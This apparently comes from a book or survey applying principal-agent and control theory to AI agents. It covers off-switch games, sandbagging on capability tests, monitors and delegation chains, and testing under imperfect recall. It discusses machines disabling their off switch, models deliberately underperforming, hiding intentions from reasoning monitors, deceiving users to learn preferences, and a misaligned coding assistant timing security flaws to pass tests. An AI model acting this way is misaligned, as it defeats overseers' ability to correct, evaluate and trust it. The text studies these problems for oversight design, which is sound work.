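In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen, who later devised the information fields described earlier, showed how much changes when one member's action affects what the other sees. In his problem two controllers try to bring a quantity to zero. Call the first one the agent and the second the principal. The agent sees the starting value X₀ exactly and adjusts it by U₁. The principal sees the result only through noise, N, and makes the final adjustment, U₂:

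X₁ = X₀ + U₁, Y = X₁ + N, X₂ = X₁ − U₂.

X₀ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and N with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two share the cost

k²E[U₁²] + E[X₂²].

Only the agent knows the value, but he incurs a cost when he makes adjustments, whereas the principal can adjust at no cost.

The usual example has σ = 5 and k = 0.2. With linear rules, the lowest cost is 0.96, which the agent can reach by either leaving or removing about 96 per cent of X₀. If he instead moves every positive value of X₀ to 5 and every negative value to −5, his adjustments cost 0.404 on average. The principal can almost always tell 5 from −5 despite the noise, so she removes nearly everything that is left, and the total cost stays at about 0.404.

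For example, if X₀ is 3.2, the agent moves it to 5 at a cost of 0.04 × 1.8² ≈ 0.13. Because of noise, the principal may observe 4.1, but she knows that X₁ must be 5 and subtracts 5, leaving no error. Under the first linear rule, the agent would have moved the value to 3.07. With the same noise, the principal would have observed 2.17 and subtracted 2.08, leaving an error of 0.99. The agent cannot send a message, so he uses his action to make the value easy to recognise.

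Linear rules are best when one controller faces such a problem with full information, and they remain best for some teams. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues call an information structure quasi-classical if anyone whose information depends on another member's action also has that member's information. Here the principal's observation depends on the agent's action, but she does not know the X₀ on which he based it, so the structure is not quasi-classical. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) explains that this makes the optimisation problem non-convex. For example, the two linear solutions each have a cost of 0.96, but the rule halfway between them, X₁ = 0.5X₀, has a cost of at least 1.11. Each linear solution is a Nash equilibrium, so neither party could improve on it alone, although together they could cut the cost by more than half.

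Researchers later found better rules than the two-point one by numerical search, but they did not find an exact solution. Lu and Li (2026) claim in a preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, to have found exactly when linear rules are best. By their result, linear rules are best for every k if σ is at most ½, but if σ is 5, they are best only when k is at least about 1.98, where the agent's adjustments cost about 98 times as much as in the usual example. Lu and Li also argue that below this boundary no exact solution belongs to a broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes every rule made up of finitely many polynomial pieces. Such rules may still come very close to the lowest possible cost.

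Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the main difficulty remains even if the controllers can talk to each other over a separate channel, as real controllers might. They also study versions with bounded noise or an adversarial disturbance. In these versions, rules that round the value to one of a set of points can outperform linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

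### A machine that has to infer the goal

In an assistance game, a human principal and a machine agent receive the same payoff, but only the human knows how that payoff depends on what happens. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human's goal is the only hidden information. The principal therefore knows more than the agent, the reverse of the usual case with hidden information.

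As in Witsenhausen's problem, one player may act partly to inform the other. Suppose the principal does one job today and the machine does the next ten. She prefers the work done either fast or thoroughly, with equal odds. Today, a standard method is worth 1 whichever she prefers, while working in her preferred style is worth 0.9. Each of the machine's jobs is worth 1 if it uses her preferred style and 0 otherwise. If she uses the standard method, the machine has to guess, and the total is 1 + 5 = 6 on average. If she works in her preferred style, she loses 0.1 today, but the machine learns which style to use and the total rises to 0.9 + 10 = 10.9. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) report in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways to share information, seek it and answer questions.

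Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same approach to study whether a machine would let a human turn it off. A machine considering an action can take it at once and bypass the human's control, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or turn the machine off.

Let the action be worth +2 or −1 with equal odds, and suppose only the human can see which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the machine waits, she allows the action when it is worth +2 and stops it when it is worth −1, so waiting is worth 1. In general, if U is the value of the action, the gain from waiting over the machine's next best option is

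Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)}.

The first term is the machine's gain over switching itself off, and the second is its gain over acting at once. In the example they are 1 and 0.5, so Δ is 0.5. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

This result depends on who has the information. If only the machine sees the value and it always waits, the human learns nothing from the waiting. She allows the action because it is worth 0.5 on average. The machine would do better to act when the value is +2 and switch itself off when it is −1.

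| Who sees the value | Machine always waits | Machine decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Machine only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### When each side knows something

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) generalises the first two rows. If the machine's information adds nothing to the human's, the machine always waits in at least one best joint plan. If the human's information adds nothing to the machine's, the machine never waits in at least one best joint plan. Neither result requires either player to know the full state of the world.

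When each side knows something the other does not, the best plan may lie in between. In one of their examples, a machine has some code that would delete files on a human's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
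|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for the human's decision, she stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1. They do better if the machine runs old code at once and waits only with new code. She still makes the same choices, but they now apply only to new code, where they are always right. The average rises to 1.75, compared with 2 if they could pool their information. A perfectly rational human should therefore sometimes let a machine that shares her goal act without asking.

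Giving the human more information can make the machine wait less. Garber and colleagues change the example to three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version, the machine should always wait. She then allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If she sees the whole number, the machine should run type A at once and wait only with type B, which she stops on version 1.0 and allows on the others. The average rises to 1.33. If the machine still waited with both types, she would have to stop all code on version 1.0 to avoid the −5, and the average would be 1.17.

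Giving either side more information never lowers the payoff from the best joint plan, whereas in the earlier games of conflicting interests a better-informed principal could end up worse off. But Garber and colleagues prove that more information or a larger set of messages can make the machine defer either more or less. The machine can always defer without lowering the best payoff if it can tell the human everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if she can tell it everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the machine one extra message can change the best plan from one in which it always defers to one in which it almost never does.

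The human must also understand the plan. Garber and colleagues consider a human who infers nothing from the machine's waiting and judges each action only by what she sees herself. Giving her more information can then lower the shared payoff.

### Why an assistant might hide information

A machine that shares the human's goal may still have reason to limit what she sees. In one example by Emmons and colleagues, a programmer asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that she picks a version that works.

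Emmons and colleagues distinguish between withholding information through a single action and withholding it through a policy. Suppose an assistant removes incompatible versions from a list before showing it to a user. She learns less from the shorter list than from the full one if she knows only that some entries are missing, but more if she knows the assistant's policy, because she can then infer that every remaining version is compatible. They prove that some best joint plan never withholds information at the policy level. An assistant that has no private information, or that can send messages freely, doesn't need to withhold information through single actions either. In practice, though, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

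An assistant may also hide information to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, while the assistant needs to know whether she prefers graphics processors for a later job. If she picks the computer she likes better, her choice reveals nothing about her preference for graphics processors. The assistant could falsely describe one of the computers as having them and see which she picks. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preferences, or if the two have agreed on how her choice of computer will signal them.

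Information also matters because people make mistakes. Suppose a programmer has to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal odds. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she errs more often when she thinks less is at stake. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, so she rarely errs and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she often errs when the better setting is worth only 1, and her average falls to about 3.86.

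They also simulated a choice among five products, each with one feature visible to the human and another that only the assistant might see. Hiding products helped the assistant pass on its information but lost some of the human's. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the payoff. When it knew more, hiding more products raised the payoff, up to a point. When the human's choices were almost random, the assistant did best to hide four products, which made the choice for her. The simulation modeled human error with a formula and involved no human subjects.

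### Certainty, mistakes and the cost of asking

The machine in the off-switch game has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is worth −1 with probability p and +2 otherwise, waiting is worth p more than acting at once. The difference is 0.5 when the odds are even but only 0.01 when p is 1 per cent. A machine certain that the action is worth +2 gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the human might stop it by mistake, it acts at once, even if its certainty is unjustified.

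Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a machine that receives noisy evidence about what a customer wants. When the machine was more uncertain than the evidence justified, it was more likely to wait but less useful. The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, because an overly uncertain machine was worse at picking one to propose.

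The human may also make mistakes. If the odds are even again and she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 1 − 1.5e, which beats 0.5 only if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the child is much more likely than the car to be wrong.

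They derive a general condition for a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and C the event that she overrules what the machine would have done on its best guess. The gain from waiting is

Δ = v · E[π′(U)] − |m| · Pr(C).

The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the human's approval depends strongly on the value of the action. The second term is the machine's average loss if the human overruled it equally often but at random. The machine should therefore wait if her decisions are informative enough to make up for the interruptions.

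Asking may also have drawbacks, such as taking up the human's time. If each question reduces the payoff by c, waiting is worth 1 − c in the original example, and the machine should ask whenever c is below 0.5. But if the machine's estimate of the chance of harm is only 1 per cent, it should ask only if c is below 0.01. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if getting feedback does not reduce the payoff.

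In the original game, the human is also the machine's only source of information about the action's value. Suppose the machine could instead disable the switch, learn the value itself, which reduces the payoff by 0.1, and then decide. Its expected payoff would be 0.9. Waiting for the human yields 1 if she never errs but only 0.85 if she errs one time in ten, in which case the machine would do better to disable the switch.

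## Which assumptions change when the agent is an automated system?

Most of the models so far assume that the agent wants money, that the principal knows his preferences and abilities, and that he works for her alone. These assumptions are doubtful when the agent is software that writes code or makes purchases on someone's behalf.

Three recent theoretical papers adapt the models to automated agents. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) is a September draft labeled preliminary. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) is dated June. Tian finished the first draft of *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) in September and revised it in October. None of the papers lists a journal acceptance or reports an experiment.

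### Rewards and permissions instead of pay

Software has no use for wages, but its developer can reward it during training. Reinforcement learning makes actions more or less likely depending on their scores. Once the software is in use, whoever controls its access to files, accounts and tools can block some actions. Bergemann and colleagues treat both methods as a schedule that assigns a reward to each action, with minus infinity for a blocked action.

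Training scores cost the principal almost nothing, and she can set them as high or low as she likes. In the running example, the 2.5 bonus for success cost her 2.25 on average. If the bonus is a training score instead, she keeps that money but still pays for any extra computing that careful work requires.

Changing the agent's reward can also achieve more than restricting its actions. In the earlier example of delegation without payment, the principal wanted an action a equal to the state θ, while the agent wanted θ + 0.25. The best cap on the action left her with an expected loss of 0.042. Suppose she can instead subtract 0.5a from the agent's payoff, making it −(a − θ − 0.25)² − 0.5a. The agent then does best by choosing a = θ, so she loses nothing even though she never sees θ. This is an affine incentive rule like those of the control theorists, most of which also give the agent no right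 to refuse.

With several agents, free rewards appear to make the principal even more powerful. She can ask each agent for its type and score the answer by how well it predicts the other agents' answers. Bergemann and colleagues show that if each type of agent has different expectations about the others, large enough rewards can bring about any outcome. They present this result as a benchmark, and Tian finds a limit to it. Suppose types vary continuously, and an agent that misstates its type by h gains h but loses 100h² in score. The agent then gains from any lie smaller than 0.01. A larger penalty makes the profitable lies smaller but never eliminates them.

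The problem of hidden action also remains, because a reward can depend only on what the developer can measure. If she rewards code for passing a set of tests, she also rewards code that passes without doing the job. Kolt (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in the law review article *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. The fact that training rewards are free answers this objection only where the developer can measure what she wants.

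### Preferences that nobody chose

Subtracting 0.5a works only if the principal knows that the agent's bias is 0.25. An AI system's preferences emerge as it learns to predict text and then to carry out rewarded tasks. Its developer does not set them directly and can only estimate them.

This uncertainty hurts the principal even if the average bias stays the same. Suppose the bias is 0 or 0.5 with equal odds, and the principal can only cap the action. If she knows the bias, she sets the best cap for each case and loses 0.042 on average. If she doesn't, her best single cap is about 0.65, and she loses 0.054 on average. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean how narrow this uncertainty is. They find that reducing the uncertainty and reducing the average bias are complements, meaning that progress on either makes progress on the other more valuable.

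A more basic objection is that AI systems may have no stable preferences, only responses that change with the wording of a request. Bergemann and colleagues reply that a system's preferences can be understood literally, as whatever its training has reinforced, or as a compact description of its choices, which is how economists often understand human preferences. In support of the second reading, they cite Chen and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard tests of consistency, and Mazeika and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger models chose more consistently. They also expect competition to favour consistent systems, because a system that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where it began.

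An automated system's measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so results about them may hold only for the prompt used. This makes them less useful for applying principal-agent models, because a developer has to choose rewards before she knows what users will ask. But some of the behaviour in these models does not require stable preferences or planning. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, they will keep any that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

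### Abilities that can be hidden but not faked

Developers discover what an AI system can do by testing it, and the system may do badly on purpose. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the agent's type therefore includes more than its preferences. It also covers the actions the agent can carry out, its initial belief about the state of the world, and the accuracy of the information it will receive about that state. The game runs as follows:

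1. Chance determines the state and the agent's type, and the agent learns its type.
2. The agent reports a type, which in practice may mean taking a set of tests.
3. Under a rule to which the principal has committed, the agent receives a recommendation for each signal it might see and a reward for each action.
4. The agent sees its signal and acts.

The revelation principle still holds, so the principal can look for a rule under which the agent is honest and obedient. But the agent has fewer ways to lie, because a more capable agent can imitate a less capable one by failing tests on purpose, while no agent can pass a test beyond its ability. People can hide their skills too, and economists have studied such one-sided lies since the 1980s. This matters especially for AI because companies use test results to make deployment decisions. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models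 deliberately did worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak agent can take any action up to 0.8, and a strong one any action up to 1. As before, the principal wants an action equal to θ and the agent wants a higher one, but the principal can now set the cap based on the test result.

If the weak agent has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, the principal would like to cap them at 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The test lets her do so because a strong agent that failed on purpose would only get a tighter cap, and a weak agent could not pass to get the looser one.

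Now suppose the weak agent has a bias of 0.1 and the strong agent has a bias of 0.4. The principal would like to cap the strong agent at 0.6 and let the weak one go up to its limit of 0.8. But the strong agent would then fail the test on purpose so that it could also go up to 0.8. She cannot give the strong agent a tighter cap than the weak one, so her best option is to cap both at about 0.71, which requires no test. The table gives her expected losses.

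| | Without a test | With a test | If she knew the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent is less biased | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Stronger agent is more biased | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.042 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove the same result for a continuous range of abilities. If bias falls as ability rises, evaluation before deployment gives the principal the same payoff as full information. If bias rises with ability, evaluation gives her no more than the best single cap. When bias first rises and then falls, she may have to give agents of moderate ability the same cap, but she can loosen it for agents that turn out to be very able.

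The principal must know how bias varies with ability, which is a demanding assumption. If she set caps of 0.6 and 0.9 because she believed stronger agents were less biased, but the opposite was true, she would lose 0.064 and do worse than if she had not used the test.

### Limiting what the agent sees and how often it acts

Fudenberg and Liang consider a principal who neither rewards the agent nor asks it for a report. The agent either shares her goal or wants the exact opposite, and she does not know which. She can limit the information it receives and set how often it acts.

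In the paper's example, a treatment helps 4 patients in 9. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without the agent, the principal treats nobody and gets 0. Suppose she gives the agent unrestricted information and tells it to treat 4/9 of the patients. At best, it picks exactly those who benefit, and she gets 4/9. At worst, it picks only patients who do not benefit, and she gets −4/9. If she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8, this is worth −1/9 to her, so she would rather not use the agent. Changing the treatment rate does not help, because with unrestricted information her loss in the worst case is always at least as large as her gain in the best case.

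She can improve the trade-off by limiting the information so that, however the agent sorts the patients, at least a third of those in every category would benefit, and by lowering the treatment rate to 1/6. In the best case, everyone treated benefits and she gets 1/6. In the worst case, only a third of them benefit and she gets −1/18. With the same weights, this is worth 1/36, the most she can achieve.

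The limit deliberately stops the agent from identifying patients whom the treatment would almost certainly fail, but not those whom it would almost certainly help. Suppose the principal limited both, so that the success rate in every category lay between 1/3 and 5/9. The treatment rate that gives an aligned agent the most scope would then be one half, and at that rate she would get 1/18 at best and −1/6 at worst. Her expected payoff would be −1/12, so she would do better to treat nobody. If the agent can identify clear successes, it can do more good with fewer treatments, and a low treatment rate also limits the harm it can do.

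The asymmetry reverses for patients whom the treatment usually helps. The agent is then useful for finding the few who should not have it, so the principal lets it identify clear failures and may limit how well it can identify clear successes.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that the principal should rely on the agent most in groups where the treatment helps about half the time. In their example, it helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the principal becomes more cautious, she stops using the agent for the oldest group first, then the middle group, and finally the youngest. For the oldest, she cannot guarantee a success rate above 1/10 in every category, because that is the average for the whole group, so a hostile agent could still do great harm.

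The quotas described earlier removed a constant bias even when the principal did not know its size or direction, but a quota cannot do this when the agent may want to choose the worst cases. Limits on information can help, but only if the principal knows how much the inputs reveal. A very able system may extract more from a medical record than she realised it contained. Fudenberg and Liang treat these limits as free choices and leave deriving them from real data to later work.

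### Permissions that depend on past conduct

The models so far cover a single decision. Tian extends the analysis to a relationship in which the agent's abilities and preferences may change and its conduct affects what it may do later. He distinguishes verification from monitoring. Verification determines which claims an agent can support about its type, while monitoring produces evidence about the agent, its actions or the state of the world. An agent can verify an ability by passing a difficult programming test, whereas a log of the files it opened is monitoring evidence about its conduct.

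Future permissions can motivate the agent in place of pay. In one example, two agents compete for a single future deployment that is worth 1 to each of them. The discount factor is 0.9, and performing at level a lowers an agent's payoff by a²/2. The principal sees both performances and gives the first agent the deployment with probability ½ + 0.4(a₁ − a₂). Each agent then chooses a performance level of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, although neither receives any immediate reward. The prospect of deployment resembles the promised value in a human contract, and it also requires the principal to keep her promise. The example further assumes that the agents value being deployed.

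The same incentive can make a test less reliable. Suppose performing d below its true ability reduces an agent's payoff by d²/2, and each point of its score lowers its chance of deployment by 0.5 if the principal uses the result. With the same deployment value and discount factor, a sufficiently able agent underperforms by 0.45 if the principal always uses the score, by 0.225 if she uses it half the time, and not at all if she never does. The test measures performance perfectly in all three cases. A principal who knew the agent's preferences could add the shortfall back to the score, but she often doesn't know them.

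Tian shows that better monitoring never hurts a principal who can commit to blurring or ignoring the results. The principal in Crémer's model was worse off with better information because she could not commit to this. Even with commitment, disclosing everything may not be best.

Tian's example resembles the earlier one, where the principal sometimes did not mention a long task. An agent that sees all the evidence invests only when conditions are good, but a principal who also recommends investing in some of the bad cases can get it to invest more often. In a longer relationship, disclosure can also affect how the agent behaves before the evidence exists, as with the test that leads the agent to underperform.

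### The cost and delay of reading logs

A program can record every command it runs, so the principal may be able to see exactly what it did as well as the result, but someone has to read the records. In the earlier example with checks costing 0.5, the principal saved money by checking rarely and paying a large sum when she found careful work. If she controls the agent only through permissions, the size of the reward is limited. Suppose careful work lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the agent loses permissions worth 20 if a check finds quick work. She then has to check at least one job in twenty. That is easy if the agent does one job a day, but if it does 10,000, she has to read 500 logs a day. Kolt's point about speed and scale applies most strongly here.

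Logs can also become less informative once rewards depend on them. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning could learn to hide its intentions while still exploiting the task.

The principal may also learn of the agent's actions late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, and OpenAI learned of this in August. Until then, it could not take the incident into account in any decision about the agent.

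The effect of a delay in discovering careless work depends on how much the agent can do in the meantime. Suppose an agent gets 2 from each careful job and 3 from each careless one. It loses its permissions for good once the principal discovers careless work, and each job has a 1 per cent chance of being its last in any case. The agent has reason to work carefully only if the principal would discover careless work within 109 jobs. That allows a delay of more than three months for a person who does one job a day, but less than two hours for a program that does one a minute.

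### More than one principal

Often one company trains a system, another builds it into a product, and a user gives it instructions. The first company controls the training rewards, while the second company and the user may control the system's permissions. The main results of all three theoretical papers assume a single designer, so they apply directly only if these parties have the same goals and information.

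As in the team problems described earlier, principals who share a goal can still do badly when each acts without knowing what the other has done. Suppose the agent again has a bias of 0.25, and the developer and the company that adapts the system both want an action equal to θ. To correct the bias, each subtracts 0.5a from the agent's score, unaware that the other has done the same. The agent then chooses θ − 0.25, and they lose 0.0625, the same as if neither had corrected the bias. The developer may also not share the test results. In the example where stronger agents were less biased, a user who sets permissions without seeing the results loses 0.047 instead of 0.042.

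If the parties' goals differ, they also need to settle whose instructions take priority. Kolt gives the example of a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or who is liable if it causes harm. Kolt draws on principles from the common law of agency to fill such gaps, and argues that applying them to AI will require new legal and technical infrastructure. Software has no money to pay damages, so liability has to fall on the people or companies behind it.

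### Chains of delegation

An automated agent may delegate part of its task to another agent, or the principal may use one system to supervise another. The supervisor is then both an agent of the principal and a principal to the system below it. Bergemann and colleagues study a chain in which a human relies on a weak monitor to control a stronger system, the actor. The monitor knows the actor's bias but has a bias of its own.

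Suppose the monitor wants an action of θ + 0.1, and the actor's bias is either 0 or 0.3. The monitor may be able to allow or refuse the actor's choice (refusal leads to a default action of 0.5), decide which actions to permit, or set the actor's rewards. The table gives the human's expected loss.

| What the monitor controls | Actor's bias is 0 | Actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | 0 | 0.09 |
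| The permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The actor's rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A monitor that sets the rewards makes the actor choose θ + 0.1 in every case, so it replaces the actor's bias with its own. Whether the human should let it do this depends on how likely the actor is to have a bias of 0.3. If the probability is below about 9 per cent, she should let the monitor only approve or refuse. Between about 9 and 12 per cent, she should let it choose the permitted actions, and above about 12 per cent, she should let it set the rewards.

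She can do even better by restricting which rewards the monitor can choose. Suppose the actor's bias can take any value from 0 to 0.3. She offers the monitor a list of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias for actions between 0 and 1. Each schedule also permits two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, with rewards that tempt the actor only if the monitor has chosen the wrong schedule.

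The monitor would prefer to understate the actor's bias by 0.1, so that the actor would choose θ + 0.1. But the actor would then jump to 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss would be 0.056, compared with 0.01 under the right schedule, so it chooses the right one. The actor then chooses θ, and the human loses nothing. She only needs to know an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

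The scheme requires the monitor to know the actor's bias exactly. If the monitor mistakenly understated the bias by 0.05, the actor would choose 1.8 in one case in twenty, and the human would lose 0.036. If a monitor free to set any rewards made the same mistake, the human would lose only 0.0225. The scheme also assumes that the monitor and the actor do not collude. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

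## What if an automated agent cannot tell a test from the real task?

Developers test both what an AI system can do and how it will behave. The principal learns nothing from a behavioural test if the agent recognises it and cares only about the real task. A misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with the principal's, will behave well until she deploys it and then pursue its own goals. In the same way, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode only during them.

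The principal may be able to hide which tasks are real by running many copies of the agent, or by resetting it after every task, so that it has no memory of earlier ones. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study what testing can achieve in this case. Their agent has an extreme form of imperfect recall called absentmindedness, in which it does not know whether it has already faced its current decision. Economists first studied absentmindedness using the example of a forgetful driver.

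### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. Both exits therefore lie in one information set, which breaks the usual rule that no play passes through the same information set twice.

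He cannot plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. But he can toss a coin at each. If he continues with probability p, he expects

4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would give him only 1.

Now he reaches an exit. If he made this trip many times, he would come to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two trips in three, so he should believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. With that belief, he would choose p = 1/3 if he could reset p for this exit and any later one. He wants to change his plan even though he still wants the same things and has learned nothing that he did not expect in the bar. The only plan he would not want to revise is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

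The conflict disappears if he can change only what he does now and takes his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at p = 2/3. Leaving gives him 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives him 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry defend this reading in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) and conclude that there is no paradox.

His beliefs are also open to dispute. He could count trips instead of exits, keeping the probability he gave each trip in the bar and dividing it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. He would then believe with probability 2/3 that he is at the first exit. If he took his action at the other exit as fixed, he would prefer to continue for certain. But if he assumes that he decides the same way at both exits, p = 2/3 is again best. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity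 of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study both pairings of a belief rule with a decision rule.

The wrong pairing can lose money. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the driver passes one exit if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If he counts trips, he believes the coin landed heads with probability one half. Suppose someone at each exit offers him a bet that pays 1.10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. If he judges each bet in isolation, he accepts, and he loses 0.45 per trip on average because he loses twice after tails.

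Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) write in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, that they are still confused about how to resolve the paradox. They point out that each proposed solution adds an assumption that the game does not contain, such as one about whether the driver at one exit can decide what he will do at the next. Chen and colleagues assume that their agent reasons in one of the ways that lead it to follow the best plan it could have made in advance. They suggest that a designer might be able to choose how an AI system reasons in such cases.

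### Tests as wrong exits

In their model, the agent faces N tests and then, if the principal deploys it, the real task. Each time, it takes a good or a bad action. In the real task, the principal gets G from the good action and −1 from the bad one. An aligned agent gets the same payoffs as the principal, while a misaligned agent gets R from the bad action and −1 from the good one. Without deployment, everyone gets 0. The principal can't punish the agent or restrict its actions, so her only decision is whether to deploy it.

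Suppose she deploys it only if it takes the good action in every test. An aligned agent always does. A misaligned agent has the driver's problem, since a bad action in a test is a wrong exit that leaves it with nothing. It cannot tell the rounds apart, so it takes the good action with the same probability p in all of them and expects

pᴺ[R(1−p) − p].

The derivative is zero at

p = N/(N+1) × R/(R+1).

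Suppose R is 1, G is 0.5, and half of all agents are misaligned. Without tests, the principal would deploy nothing and get 0. If she could see which agents were aligned, she would get 0.25.

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned agent behaves well in each round | Chance that it passes every test | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
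| 9 | 0.45 | 0.0008 | 0.250 |

Each extra test makes the agent more careful, because any given round is less likely to be the real task. But it also gives the principal another chance to catch the agent, and Chen and colleagues prove that this second effect always outweighs the first.

The number of tests she needs depends on R. With many tests, the chance of passing them all is close to 0.37 × (R/(R+1))ᴺ. An agent with R = 9 passes nine tests 15 per cent of the time. If R is 99, she needs about 590 tests to bring the chance below one in a thousand.

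In the limiting case, the agent loses nothing by behaving well in the real task. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has an even chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one wants to insert security flaws. If it inserted them in a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that chooses its rate strategically inserts a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It passes all the tests 37 per cent of the time, so after a clean record the company should still think it misaligned with probability 0.27. More testing would hardly change that probability, but it would reduce the harm, from about 10 flaws after 1,000 tests to about one after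 10,000.

An agent that gains something from behaving well in the real task is easier to control. Suppose it has the driver's payoffs, 4 for the bad action and 1 for the good one. With one test, it behaves well with probability 2/3, the same probability with which the driver continues. With three or more tests, it always behaves well.

### Catching the agent or making it behave

Tests under imperfect recall can help the principal in two ways, which Chen and colleagues call screening and disciplining. Screening reveals a misaligned agent before she deploys it. Disciplining leads a misaligned agent that passes the test to behave well some of the time in the real task, because it cannot tell the task from a test.

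A misaligned agent will behave well with a probability of at most R/(R+1), because above that it would do better to fail the tests. The principal gains from deploying an agent she knows to be misaligned only if it behaves well with a probability above 1/(G+1). Both conditions can hold only if RG is greater than 1. If R = 1 and G = 0.5, RG is 0.5, so the best she can do is screen.

If instead R = 3 and G = 1, a misaligned agent will behave well up to 75 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent is enough to make it worth deploying. Perfect screening would give the principal 0.5. She can do better by passing any agent that behaves well in at least 70 per cent of a very large number of tests. A misaligned agent then behaves well slightly more than 70 per cent of the time, so she deploys nearly every agent and gets about 0.7. As she raises the number of tests and moves the pass mark towards 75 per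 cent, her payoff approaches 0.75.

### Memory and commitment

If the agent remembers earlier rounds, the principal can still keep it uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose she commits to drawing a number from 0 to 99, all equally likely, and to deploying the agent after a perfect record. Every round is equally likely to be the real one. A misaligned agent gains nothing by waiting, because it would have to behave well in rounds that might be real, so it takes the bad action in the first round. That round is a test 99% of the time. With R = 1 and G = 0.5, the principal gets 0.245.

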